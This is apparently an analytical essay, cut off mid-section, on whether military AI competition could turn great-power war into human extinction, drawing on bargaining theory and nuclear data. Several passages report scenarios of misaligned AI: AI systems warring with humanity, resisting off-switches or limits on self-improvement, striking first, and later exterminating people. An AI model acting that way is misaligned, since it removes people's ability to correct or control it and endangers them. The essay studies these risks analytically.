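# Could AI-Driven Military Competition Turn Great-Power War into Human Extinction?

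## The claim, its three versions and the background it needs

A great-power war is a direct war between two or more of the strongest states, all of which now have nuclear weapons. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might do serious harm and how to prevent it, argue that military AI could make such a war easier to start, faster to escalate and harder to stop. In the most alarming version of the argument, the war would continue until everyone was dead.

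Extinction means the death of every human being. A war could kill billions of people and destroy every government that fought in it without causing extinction.

The argument centres on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, the Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches an area for radar transmitters and crashes into them. Newer models can look for armoured vehicles or particular people.

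### The argument from military competition

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sets out the argument in its chapter on the "AI race", starting with domestic politics. Leaders hesitate to send troops into battle, and public support for a war tends to fall as it drags on and casualties rise. A state that attacks with autonomous weapons puts few of its own soldiers at risk, so its leaders face less scrutiny at home. Remotely piloted drones already offer some of this advantage, but they need human operators and an enemy can jam their signals, and autonomy could remove both limits.

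War might also begin without anyone choosing it. AI systems that process battlefield information quickly speed up combat, which leaves people less time to think, so commanders hand more decisions to AI to keep up. If two rivals both let computers retaliate automatically, a false alarm on one side could trigger a real attack, the other side's systems would answer it, and the exchange could grow before any human could step in. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs amplified ordinary price movements and about a trillion dollars of stock value vanished within minutes. The market soon recovered, but a war might do much more lasting damage.

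Their evidence that governments would delegate retaliation in this way is thin. They cite MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency programme revealed by a leak in 2014, which was meant to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. Blocking cyberattacks is very different from launching missiles, and it was only suggested that MonsterMind might one day strike back without human involvement.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state might build such forces even if its leaders understood the danger. In their example, which uses invented numbers, leaders believe that a new weapons programme carries a 10 per cent chance of human extinction and that going without it means a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Those leaders might rationally accept the risk of extinction.

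Whether they should depends on how much worse they think extinction is than defeat. To calculate the threshold, we write *L* for the loss from defeat and *X* for the loss from extinction, and count victory as no loss.

- Holding back costs 0.99*L* on average.
- Going ahead costs 0.10*X*, if the programme otherwise guarantees victory. It is the better bet whenever *X* is less than 9.9 times *L*.
- If the rival builds the same weapons and the war becomes an even contest, going ahead costs 0.10*X* + 0.45*L*, and the threshold drops to 5.4 times *L*.

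A leader who thought extinction a hundred times worse than defeat would refuse in both cases. The argument therefore depends on a psychological premise, stated in the chapter, that people at war often see the struggle as existential, so defeat already feels close to the worst thing possible. It also depends on whose losses the leader counts, because most of the people extinction would kill live in other countries.

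The 10 per cent in this example is the chance of losing control over weaponised AI, or of leaking a pathogen from an automated bioweapons laboratory. Fear of losing a war drives the decision, but the preparations would cause the extinction. In the chapter's fictional story, an automated war ends quickly, with "devastating consequences for both sides", before anyone has worked out how it began. So Hendrycks and colleagues argue that military competition could lead to extinction, but not that an automated war would have to end that way.

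*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) collects several objections to the claim that military competition over AI leads to war, including one from Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre doubts that the AI competition is an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology that can't be counted like warheads and military spending on it falls far short of the abnormal growth that marks a real race. He sees something closer to an ordinary security dilemma, in which one state's precautions make another feel less safe. Arms races also do not reliably cause wars, though they are most dangerous inside an existing rivalry, such as the one between the United States and China. The paper leaves it "genuinely open" whether faster military AI development makes great-power war more probable. These objections weaken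 the idea that racing causes war more than the idea that rivals will build the weapons anyway.

A related claim is often given the same name. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* also attributes the risk to great-power rivalry, but the danger it describes is that hurried developers release an AI system whose goals they cannot control. This could happen without a war, so evidence about war is only indirectly relevant to it.

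### Who is fighting whom

People who warn of an AI-driven war to extinction have at least three different wars in mind.

In the least exotic version, human governments fight with AI tools and the fighting escalates to nuclear war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how this might begin. Replacing soldiers with machines makes small clashes between equals less politically damaging, so they become more frequent, and any of them may escalate. They assume no superhuman AI and grant, for the sake of argument, that the new weapons would harm no more civilians than conventional forces do. Because people still give the orders in this version and can still stop, extinction would require something like a nuclear exchange that escalates faster than they can end it.

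Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the human losses of war keep "a state of endless war from being politically feasible". That restraint might weaken if military forces no longer depended on people, because leaders could decide to fight without weighing those losses. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have had to pay some attention to their citizens because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can act more independently of them. An automated army and economy would push every state in that direction.

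*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) comes closest to a full account of this version. In its scenario, robots take over mining, farming, manufacturing and defence, so countries trade less and regard one another as expendable. Drones replace soldiers, and AI systems command fleets of tens of millions because no human staff could coordinate them. Leaders then write their red lines into the machines' instructions, partly to look tough in negotiations. A border violation triggers an automatic response that crosses a more serious red line on the other side, which triggers a further response. The conflict keeps escalating this way, and the machines go on fighting as their countries' populations die out.

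Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility to avoid and attach no probability to it. Their scenario ends with the death of "almost all humans", which falls short of extinction. The war continues because reversing it is difficult in practice and because leaders who try look weak to their constituents. The political obstacle cannot last to the end, because the constituents are the people dying, so only the practical one remains. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a reason to take the practical obstacle seriously, since a country that had come to rely on automated defences could not remove them without exposing itself to attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that human oversight may become impractical as automated operations grow more opaque. But a government facing the death of its whole population might well accept the danger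 and withdraw its automated systems. The machines would also need mines, factories and power stations that ran without people, or the war would end when they ran out of spare parts.

In the remaining version, AI systems are one of the sides. The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War* describes a scenario in which superintelligent machines fight one another and wipe out humanity in the process. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein analyzes war between AIs and humans more carefully. He starts from the bargaining model, which explains war as a failure to reach a settlement both sides would prefer. Most conflicts do not end in war, he points out, because war destroys things that both parties could have shared. He argues that bargaining is especially likely to fail between AIs and humans because neither side could easily measure the other's strength, and growth in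 AI capabilities could soon undo any deal.

Goldstein also makes an argument about limits on war, which matters more for extinction. Human enemies often limit a war by matching each other's restraint, for example by sparing cities, respecting a border or keeping prisoners alive. This kind of restraint depends on similarities that both sides recognise. An AI system may have no civilians, cities or territory, so even if both sides wanted to avoid total war, they might find no rule to agree on. The analysis covers only AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. Goldstein thinks it makes no sense to talk of bargaining with a vastly stronger one.

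Critch and Tsimerman also describe an AI-led scenario, in which people who accept an AI government win an ordinary military victory over those who reject it. The survivors live comfortably for a while after the war. The AI systems exterminate them later, once a robot economy no longer needs them.

### Five links

Each version is a chain of separate claims, and evidence for one of them may tell us little about the next.

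1. AI lowers what a side loses by fighting.
2. The lower cost makes great-power wars likelier, or makes them last longer.
3. The war escalates past the limits that both sides observed at first.
4. The destruction reaches every human population, including those far from the fighting.
5. Nothing stops the war before that point.

Anyone who says that a war AI has made easier to wage *could* end in extinction is asserting the first four. There must be at least one realistic route from such a war to extinction. If, for illustration, each of the four had an even chance given the ones before it, multiplying those chances would give the whole route a chance of about 6 per cent. An accidental war joins the chain at escalation, since nobody weighed the consequences before it began.

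The claim that such a war can end *only* in extinction rules out every other way wars end, including victory, surrender, a truce, or a side running out of weapons. If any of these could end the war first, the claim would be false, but the weaker claim that the war *could* end in extinction could still be true.

Nuclear war shows how much the two claims differ. The fighting could end within a day, but most of the deaths might come afterwards from hunger, if smoke from burning cities cooled the climate and ruined harvests. Everyone might still die in the years after a ceasefire, in which case the war would have led to extinction even though people had managed to stop it.

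The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war*, a commentary, holds that AI lacks the concern for survival that restrains people at war. Goldstein expects nearly the opposite of AI systems with goals of their own, because more power and resources would help them achieve whatever goals they have. An enemy can threaten a system that wants to keep what it has, but may be unable to deter one that is indifferent to its own destruction. Both descriptions appear in warnings about AI and war, sometimes as if they supported each other.

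### Nuclear weapons in brief

Nuclear weapons are the existing means by which a great-power war could do global damage. The estimates below are for January 2026 and come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| State | Deployed warheads | Usable stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
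|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them are on high alert, nearly all Russian or American. The figures for China and India are especially uncertain. Those for Russia and the United States have become harder to check since February 2026, when New START expired without a replacement. The two countries had declared their strategic deployments under that treaty.

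Strategic nuclear weapons are meant to threaten an enemy's homeland and long-range forces, while tactical ones are meant for battlefield targets. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States has about 3,500 strategic warheads and 200 tactical ones, while Russia has roughly 2,600 and 1,800. Tactical weapons can still be powerful. The B61-12 bomb, which American aircraft carry in the tactical role, has a maximum yield of 50 kilotons, about three times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Military planners and their critics have long worried that the first use of a tactical weapon on a battlefield would lead to strategic strikes.

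That step is not automatic, and nuclear-armed states can fight without using nuclear weapons at all. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. One brief conflict proves little about a war between the United States and China, but it is evidence against the idea that limits on fighting must fail.

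Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making its consequences unacceptable to the attacker. Between nuclear powers, it depends on a second strike, meaning retaliation with weapons that survive the enemy's first strike. Submarines are so important to deterrence because they are hard to find. About half of the usable American warheads are for submarine missiles.

The argument that war becomes more likely when fewer soldiers die in it also has a gap when nuclear deterrence applies. Drones may spare a country's soldiers, but they can't protect its cities from missiles an enemy has already launched. A nuclear power thinking of attacking another stands to lose more from retaliation against its cities than from the deaths of its troops. AI would reduce the losses its leaders expect from retaliation only if it made them believe that they could destroy or block the other side's missiles,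 or that a clash would stay too small to provoke retaliation.

Leaders may have very little time to judge whether an attack is real. A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents. In that time, sensors have to detect the launch, officers have to check the warning and pass it up, and any order has to reach the crews, so leaders may have only a few minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine close to the coast would leave even less time. The pressure is greatest under a policy of launch on warning, in which a state fires its missiles before the incoming ones can destroy them.

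Russia and the United States require two independent methods of detection to confirm an attack before they authorise a retaliatory launch of this kind. China seems to be building a similar capability. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes. Such time pressure might tempt a government to automate its response. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI is currently used in nuclear command mainly for supporting tasks such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and that it has no authority to launch weapons.

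## Theory: what happens when war becomes cheaper for one side

War destroys lives, money and often part of what the two sides are fighting over. Both would be better off if they could work out roughly how the war would end and agree to that outcome without fighting. Political scientists who study the causes of war therefore begin by asking why the two sides fight anyway. Even if AI reduces the losses from war, some will remain, so a convincing argument that AI leads to war has to explain why two governments would fail to make a deal.

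### The bargaining range

The usual way to set out the puzzle comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Two states, A and B, disagree over how to divide something, such as territory, whose total value is set to 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and both sides suffer losses from the fighting. These losses are measured relative to the value of the prize, so the same casualties count for less when a government wants the prize more.

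Suppose A and B are disputing a territory worth 1 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning it in a war, and each would lose 0.2 from the fighting. A's average gain from war is 0.5 minus 0.2, or 0.3, so it should accept any share of the territory above 0.3. B's average gain is the same, so it should accept any division that gives A less than 0.7. Any division that gives A between 0.3 and 0.7, known as the bargaining range, is therefore better than war for both.

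Suppose A replaces most of its soldiers with machines and its cost of war falls to 0.02. A will no longer accept less than 0.48, while B will still concede up to 0.7. The range has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.22, and A can hold out for more, but a peaceful settlement still exists. One would exist even if war cost A nothing, as long as it cost B something.

Lower war costs might not get A a better deal. If A knows the most B will concede to avoid war and can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand, it will ask for 0.7 whether its own costs are high or low. Lower costs help A most when B makes the offers, because the smallest offer that prevents an attack rises from 0.3 to 0.48.

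The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the two sides can divide whatever they disagree about. Some prizes look indivisible, such as a throne or a holy site, but Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because states can trade concessions on other issues or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that two states could settle a dispute over even an indivisible prize by drawing lots, with the same odds that a war would give them and none of the destruction. The main difficulty would be getting the loser to honour the draw.

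Fearon treats each state as a single actor and deliberately leaves out the possibility that leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. The argument that AI makes war easier by reducing casualties depends heavily on that possibility. Many leaders worry about the deaths of their own soldiers mainly because the public may punish them for those deaths, an effect researchers have tested in experiments. A dictator who already ignores casualties would gain less from sending drones in place of conscripts.

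Casualties are only part of what A loses in a war. An army of machines needs factories, electricity and computing centres, and an enemy that cannot kill many of A's soldiers has good reason to attack those instead. A's total losses may therefore fall much less than its casualties do.

### Bluffing and disagreements about strength

A narrow range leaves less room for error. Fearon describes two players dividing $100, who can instead fight a war that costs each of them $20. If both are certain they would win, neither will accept less than $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. When war is cheap, much less overconfidence is enough to rule out a deal. The table applies his formulas to the costs used above. Its third column assumes that both sides are equally optimistic.

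| Cost of war to A and B | Settlements both prefer to war (A's share) | No deal if each side puts its own chance of winning above | No stable deal if striking first adds more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 70% | 40 points |
| 0.02 and 0.2 | 0.48 to 0.70 | 61% | 22 points |
| 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 52% | 4 points |

Two governments that each put their chance of winning at 55 per cent could easily settle in the first two cases but could not settle in the third. Both sides of a dispute could plausibly be that optimistic.

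The last column, on surprise attacks, compares A's chance of winning if A strikes first with its chance if B does. When the gap is bigger than the two sides' combined costs, any peaceful division leaves at least one side better off attacking, so neither can trust the other to keep to it. Fearon doubts that this has ever caused a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range and so make other problems worse. He distinguishes these advantages from the case in which attacking costs less than defending, which also narrows the range but does not by itself leave the two sides unable to trust each other.

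The costs may also be secret. Suppose A knows only that war would cost B between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely. A bigger demand brings A more if B gives way, but also makes B more likely to fight. Under Fearon's formula, if A's own cost falls from 0.2 to 0.02, its best demand rises from 0.6 to 0.69 and the chance of war rises from 25 to 47.5 per cent.

In this example, cheaper war leads to more war, because a government with little to lose can demand more despite the risk of war. But this happens only if the cost falls for just one side. If B automates as well, so that its cost lies between 0 and 0.04, A's best demand drops to 0.51 and the chance of war returns to 25 per cent. If war would cost A more than 0.4, A does best to ask for exactly half, and there is no risk of war. Nuclear retaliation plausibly puts great powers in that position, however few soldiers they risk.

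A can't avoid the gamble by asking B what it would fight over, because B has reason to exaggerate. If a tough answer led A to demand less, B would give one whether or not it meant it, so A would learn nothing from the answer. In July 1914 Russian diplomats told Germany that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German secretary of state expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and discounted the warning, which turned out to be sincere.

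To be believed, a government has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops or stationing them in an ally's territory. These signals can themselves raise the risk of war. AI may also make them less informative, because sending ten thousand drones to a threatened border risks fewer lives than sending ten thousand soldiers, and so shows less resolve.

Military strength is even harder to prove than resolve. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence and knew how far their army had improved, but they could not use this to win concessions. The Russians would not have believed a bare claim of strength, and a detailed explanation of the Japanese plan would have helped them defeat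 it. Military AI could create the same difficulty. Much of it is software, which nobody can count in satellite images, and demonstrating it might show an enemy how to counter it.

Uncertainty about military strength may matter more than the effect of AI on costs. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory, that if the sides know each other's strength but not each other's costs, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to military strength, and both will accept. If strength itself is secret, no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace, because strong states need a larger share to be content and weak states will pretend to be strong unless pretending carries some risk of war.

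War can also break out without either side keeping secrets. A state can move first, for instance by putting forces on disputed ground and making it too humiliating for itself to withdraw, so that the other side must fight or give way. If both do this at once, they may end up in a war that neither wanted, as France and Britain did in the 1750s after both sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio valley. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model in which both states are tempted to try such moves. In that model, war always has some chance of breaking out if a state loses little enough by trying.

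Drones and robotic outposts would let a state try the move while risking very little. They might also make withdrawing less humiliating, which would reduce the pressure the move puts on the other side. We can't tell from the theory which effect would be larger.

### When a rival is growing stronger

All the problems so far come from what one government does not know about another. War can also start between governments that know everything about each other, if one of them is about to become much stronger. In this situation, called a commitment problem, a settlement exists that would suit both sides, but the rising state cannot be trusted to keep to it once it is stronger.

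A small example illustrates Powell's general analysis. Suppose A and B have to divide a pot worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A has a 20 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but would have a 60 per cent chance next year. A war this year decides who gets both pots and destroys some fraction of each.

B is the declining side, with an 80 per cent chance of winning a war now. War would destroy a fifth of each year's pot, leaving 1.6 in total, so attacking now gives B 0.8 × 1.6, or 1.28. If B keeps the peace, A can offer it at most the whole of this year's pot, which is worth 1. Next year A will be strong enough to push B down to what B could expect from fighting then, which is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. Peace is therefore worth up to 1.32 to B, slightly more than attacking, so B stays at peace.

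If war would destroy only a twentieth of each pot, the balance tips.

| Share of each pot that war destroys | B's return from attacking now | B's best return from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| 5% | 1.52 | 1.38 |

In the second row, B attacks even though a better deal exists for both. War would leave B with 1.52 and A with 0.38 on average, a total of 1.90 out of a possible 2. If A gave B 1.55 and kept 0.45, both would gain. But to get 1.55, B would need more than half of next year's pot, and by then A will be able to take 0.62 of it. A can promise to take less, but nobody can enforce that promise.

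In this example, B attacks if war would destroy less than about 17 per cent of each pot. That threshold depends on who makes the offers and, even more, on how long the dispute lasts. If B made the offers, it would keep a larger share next year and would attack only if war destroyed less than about 9 per cent. In Powell's full model, the two states divide a new pot every year, forever. If they care enough about the future, a 40-point rise in A's chance of winning leads to war whenever fighting would destroy less than about 29 per cent. With that threshold, B would attack in the first row as well.

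Small shifts in power are much less dangerous than large ones. When war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, even very patient states can stay at peace unless one side's chance of winning jumps by more than 25 percentage points. When war destroys a twentieth, that threshold falls to just over 5 points. If AI made war less destructive and also made military power change faster, it would lower the threshold and make shifts large enough to exceed it more likely.

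Fearon argues that the declining state in these wars fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the rising state to attack it. German leaders before 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would get its way in the Balkans and weaken Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

The theory also suggests remedies. A rising state can limit or give up the source of its new strength, and it has a selfish reason to do so if this prevents an attack. In the era of balance-of-power politics, when one European power gained territory, others expected compensation, which reduced their incentive to attack it before it grew further. An agreement to slow the development of military AI could similarly reduce the incentive to attack, provided each side could check that the other was complying.

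The low figures for destruction are the weakest part of this argument when both sides have nuclear weapons. A war that wrecked the main cities of both countries would destroy far more than 29 per cent of anything they could be fighting over. In the model, a great power has a reason to strike a rising rival only if it expects the war to stay limited or expects to escape retaliation. It might instead sabotage the rival's AI projects, which falls far short of war but could lead to it.

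Powell adds a motive for war that applies even when no state is gaining power relative to its rival. A state that must pay for deterrence indefinitely may decide that one war to remove the threat would be cheaper. He cites a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, written before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower feared that the permanent cost of staying ready would drive the country into war or dictatorship. A long competition in military AI could create the same worry, but automation might make deterrence cheaper to maintain, which would weaken the motive.

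### War between AI systems and humanity

Goldstein applies this theory to a war in which one side consists of AI systems whose goals conflict with ours and which can plan around what an opponent will do. That side could be a single system, many copies of one system acting together, or a loose coalition, and it need not be united under anything like a government. He thinks a civil war inside a weak state is one way such a conflict might begin. He expects bargaining to fail for three reasons.

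One problem is a lack of information. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and a score on a multiple-choice test is little help in predicting who would win a war. The two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from. They might fight over data and networks more than land, and weapons that work on people might have no effect on software. Researchers cannot see in any detail how an AI system arrives at its plans, and the system may behave differently in a new setting. It would also act far faster than people can.

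None of this makes war likely if both sides are equally unsure, since they might still agree on the odds. Goldstein therefore gives separate reasons why they might disagree. AI systems and people might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People may also refuse to believe that AI systems can be opponents at all, and so see no need to bargain.

His next reason is a shift in power from humanity to AI systems. AI systems improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power, though some abilities have appeared quite suddenly. Progress could speed up if AI systems help to build their successors. As the declining side, humanity would have a reason to fight early, and the AI systems, knowing this, might strike first.

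Some compromises would themselves shift power. People might demand an off-switch or a limit on how far AI systems may improve themselves. An AI system that accepted either would give up strength it might later need to defend the rest of the deal. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise here, because even a limited right to self-improvement allows a limited shift in power. But Powell's results suggest that two sides can survive limited shifts. They could agree on a series of steps, each too small to justify a war.

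These first two arguments are also in tension. If test scores are such a poor measure of military strength, a sudden jump in scores is weak evidence of a sudden jump in strength. An AI system that suddenly became better at planning would still need weapons, energy and access to the physical world before its chance of winning a war changed much.

The remaining reason is about how a war is fought once it has begun. Goldstein, borrowing from the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that enemies keep a war limited by finding focal points, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise. A coastline is one, because crossing it is unmistakable. The line between conventional and nuclear weapons is another. In the Korean War, China and the United States confined their fighting to Korea.

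He models the choice as a stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by cooperating, but each is safer not cooperating if it doubts the other will cooperate. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B fights a total war | B fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **A fights a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But if A expects B to hold nothing back, A should do the same, since it then gets 0.1 instead of 0. With these numbers, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back too. If each side lost less in a total war, so that each got 0.2 instead of 0.1, each would need to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would hold back. Smaller losses therefore make limits harder to keep, as well as making wars easier to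 start.

Focal points help by giving each side grounds for that confidence. Many of them work only because both sides have the same thing to lose, but AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory for an enemy to threaten. The computers that run them might even be inside human cities, so attacking them would kill the attacker's own people. Goldstein concludes that without something equivalent for each side to spare, such a war might move "inescapably towards total war".

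Total war is a serious danger in Goldstein's scenario, but he has not shown that it is the only possible outcome. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to solve a problem of this kind if coordination were the only obstacle, because they can talk to each other. Focal points matter most when the two sides cannot communicate. Goldstein's own proposals also assume that the two sides could create new focal points. They might publish a list matching each human city with a particular computing cluster, or AI systems might have their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, with a border that both sides could recognise.

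### What carries over to states that use AI

Goldstein writes about war between AI and humanity, so people who warn about great-power war should be careful about borrowing his conclusions. His three reasons apply quite differently when the enemies are two human governments with AI-equipped forces.

The argument about shifting power applies best to military AI. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead would be in the position of B in the two-pot example, and it could not trust the rival's promise not to exploit that lead. Compromise is awkward here too, because a limit on training more capable systems would itself affect which country was stronger. Sudden jumps in power are less certain, because an army has to buy, test and learn to use a new system, which gives its rival time to respond.

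The information problem also applies in part to war between great powers. Nobody has seen two great powers with advanced AI fight, so their generals could easily disagree about who would win. But the people on both sides would reason in similar ways, study each other's forces and have decades of experience dealing with each other, so neither side would assume that the other couldn't bargain.

The argument about focal points hardly carries over. Like all the other nuclear powers, the United States and China have cities, civilians and borders. Each can threaten what the other values most and offer to spare it. India and Pakistan found ways to limit their fighting in 2025. At most, AI would blur some of the lines. Governments have little experience of judging whether shooting down an unmanned aircraft is as serious as killing a pilot, or whether disabling a computing centre counts as an attack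 on the homeland. They could misread each other while they worked this out. The most important line, between using nuclear weapons and not using them, would be as clear as before.

Goldstein expects a total war mainly because focal points are missing. His account of how a war might start applies to great powers better than the rest of his argument does.

### How costs bring wars to an end

The costs of war give two sides a reason to settle before fighting begins and a reason to stop once it has. Suppose a government thinks it could gain an extra 10% of the prize by fighting on instead of accepting the peace terms on offer. If each month of fighting costs it the equivalent of 2% of the prize, continuing makes sense only if it expects to finish within five months. If each month costs 0.2%, it can plan for fifty. Cheaper fighting could therefore make wars longer, even if it did not make them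 more frequent.

Wars can end because of what the two sides learn from fighting, as well as because of the losses and expense. If a war began because each side overestimated its chances, the fighting shows who was wrong, and the two can then settle. Powell doubts that this explains long wars, because after a few years of fighting the two sides usually know each other well. In some cases better knowledge makes war more likely. During 1939 Britain grew surer that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler, and it went to war over Poland.

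A commitment problem is harder to resolve by fighting. If B attacks because it cannot trust a stronger A, it will still be unable to trust A after a few battles. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) complained that no existing version of the commitment problem met the historian Geoffrey Blainey's demand that a theory of why wars begin should also explain why they end. The question hardly comes up in the models of Fearon and Powell described above, because war in them is a single lottery that one side wins outright.

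A state that fights because it cannot trust its enemy's promises may refuse any truce that leaves the enemy able to recover. If any part of the theory supports the idea of a war that cannot stop, it is this one. But the state only needs its enemy to lose the power to threaten it, and disarmament, occupation or a new government would be enough. The Allies decided that they could not live with Nazi Germany, and in 1945 they ended both the war and the German threat by occupying the country, without needing to kill its population.

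A government losing a war caused by distrust can still surrender. In Fearon's model, winning means getting one's way on the issue in dispute, so killing people who have already given in would use up the winner's resources without adding to what it gains. Automation makes surrender harder in practice, because the losing government must be able to stop its machines and the winner must be able to tell that they have stopped.

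In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that states at war must not use assassins or poisoners, break the terms of a surrender, or encourage treason in the enemy's country. He thought that enemies must keep some trust in each other, or they will be unable to make peace and the war will become one of extermination. If such a war destroyed both sides, he wrote, the only perpetual peace would be in the graveyard of the human race.

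Kant's argument is an early account of a commitment problem, and it applies to AI. An army of machines that faked surrenders, or forged orders from the enemy's leaders, would make later peace offers harder to believe. But Kant was describing what might follow if trust disappeared completely, and giving a reason to ban certain methods. He did not claim that wars generally end this way. A side that has clearly lost can also hand over its weapons before it receives anything in return, so the winner needs to trust it very little, though the loser must still trust the winner.

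### Governments that no longer need their people

Whether a defeated population can trust the winner depends partly on what use the winner has for it, and the same is true of a population and its own government. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how governments depend on their citizens. If machines took over the work and the fighting, that dependence would end, and a government would lose less, in its own terms, when its people died.

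Kant argued that citizens who have to fight and pay for a war will hesitate to vote for it, whereas a ruler who owns the state can start one without giving up his banquets or hunting trips. Automation could put an elected government closer to that ruler's position, because a war would require much less sacrifice from voters.

A model by Powell shows how this might affect the decision to fight. In it, a ruling group has to share some of the country's wealth with a rival group at home to prevent a coup or a civil war. Suppose the rulers have an even chance of keeping power if the country stays at peace and an 80 per cent chance if it fights and wins, and that the country has an even chance of winning. If the rulers must give away 40 per cent of the wealth, they and the foreign enemy will fail to reach a deal only if war would destroy less than about 6 per cent of what the countries are disputing.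 If the rulers need to give away only 10 per cent, that limit rises to about 19 per cent.

Power is worth more to people who have to share less, so they will accept a more destructive war to keep it. Powell had rival factions in mind, but the same logic could apply to a whole population that had lost its bargaining power because the economy and the army no longer depended on it. But the effect disappears if war doesn't help the rulers stay in power. A government with automated police might be secure enough at home not to need a victory abroad.

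Even a government that cared nothing for its people would have a good deal to lose in a great-power war. Nuclear retaliation would threaten its factories, power stations and computing centres, as well as its leaders' lives.

More troubling, the losing side might refuse to surrender. Conquerors in the past usually wanted the people they defeated to keep working and paying taxes. That gave them a selfish reason to accept a surrender, and gave the defeated some reason to expect decent treatment. A conqueror with an automated economy would have less use for the people it defeated. If they understood this, they might fight on long after they had lost any hope of winning, because surrender would no longer look safe.

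A winner with no use for a defeated population would not necessarily want to kill it. Extermination has rarely been the aim of a war, and killing a whole population that has stopped resisting takes effort. A winner might do it out of hatred, or to take the land and resources that kept those people alive. That would kill the population of one country. To cause human extinction, the winner would also have to kill everyone in the countries that stayed out of the war, as well as its own people.

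## Experiments with people: does risking fewer soldiers make force more likely?

The argument that AI makes it easier for leaders to go to war depends partly on voters punishing them for soldiers' deaths. The political scientist John Mueller found evidence for this in opinion polls, which showed American support for wars falling as casualties mounted. But polls taken during a war can't easily separate the effect of casualties from that of other things going wrong. For example, a later study found that public support for the American mission in Somalia had already dropped before eighteen American soldiers died in a battle there in 1993, although many commentators said the deaths had turned the public against it. Polls also provide little evidence about wars that leaders avoided because they feared the losses.

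Survey experiments avoid some of these problems. Researchers invent a military operation, describe slightly different versions of it to randomly assigned groups, and compare their answers.

### Drones, troops and public support

*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) reports a series of these experiments on Americans. In one, everybody read that al-Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and had recently tried to bomb an American airliner. Some then read that the United States would attack the bases with drones, which put no American personnel at risk, while others read about bombing by crewed aircraft or a paratrooper assault. They all rated the plan they read about on a seven-point scale. Walsh and Schulzke ran the experiment twice, once with 1,000 adults representative of the US population and once with 1,202 people from an online marketplace for small jobs.

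Drone strikes got modestly more support than ground assaults by paratroopers. In the representative sample, sending troops cut the odds of a more favourable answer by about 28 per cent. If half the people had fully backed a drone strike, for example, about 42 per cent would have fully backed the ground assault. The gap was somewhat larger in the online sample. Many people supported the attack whichever method they read about.

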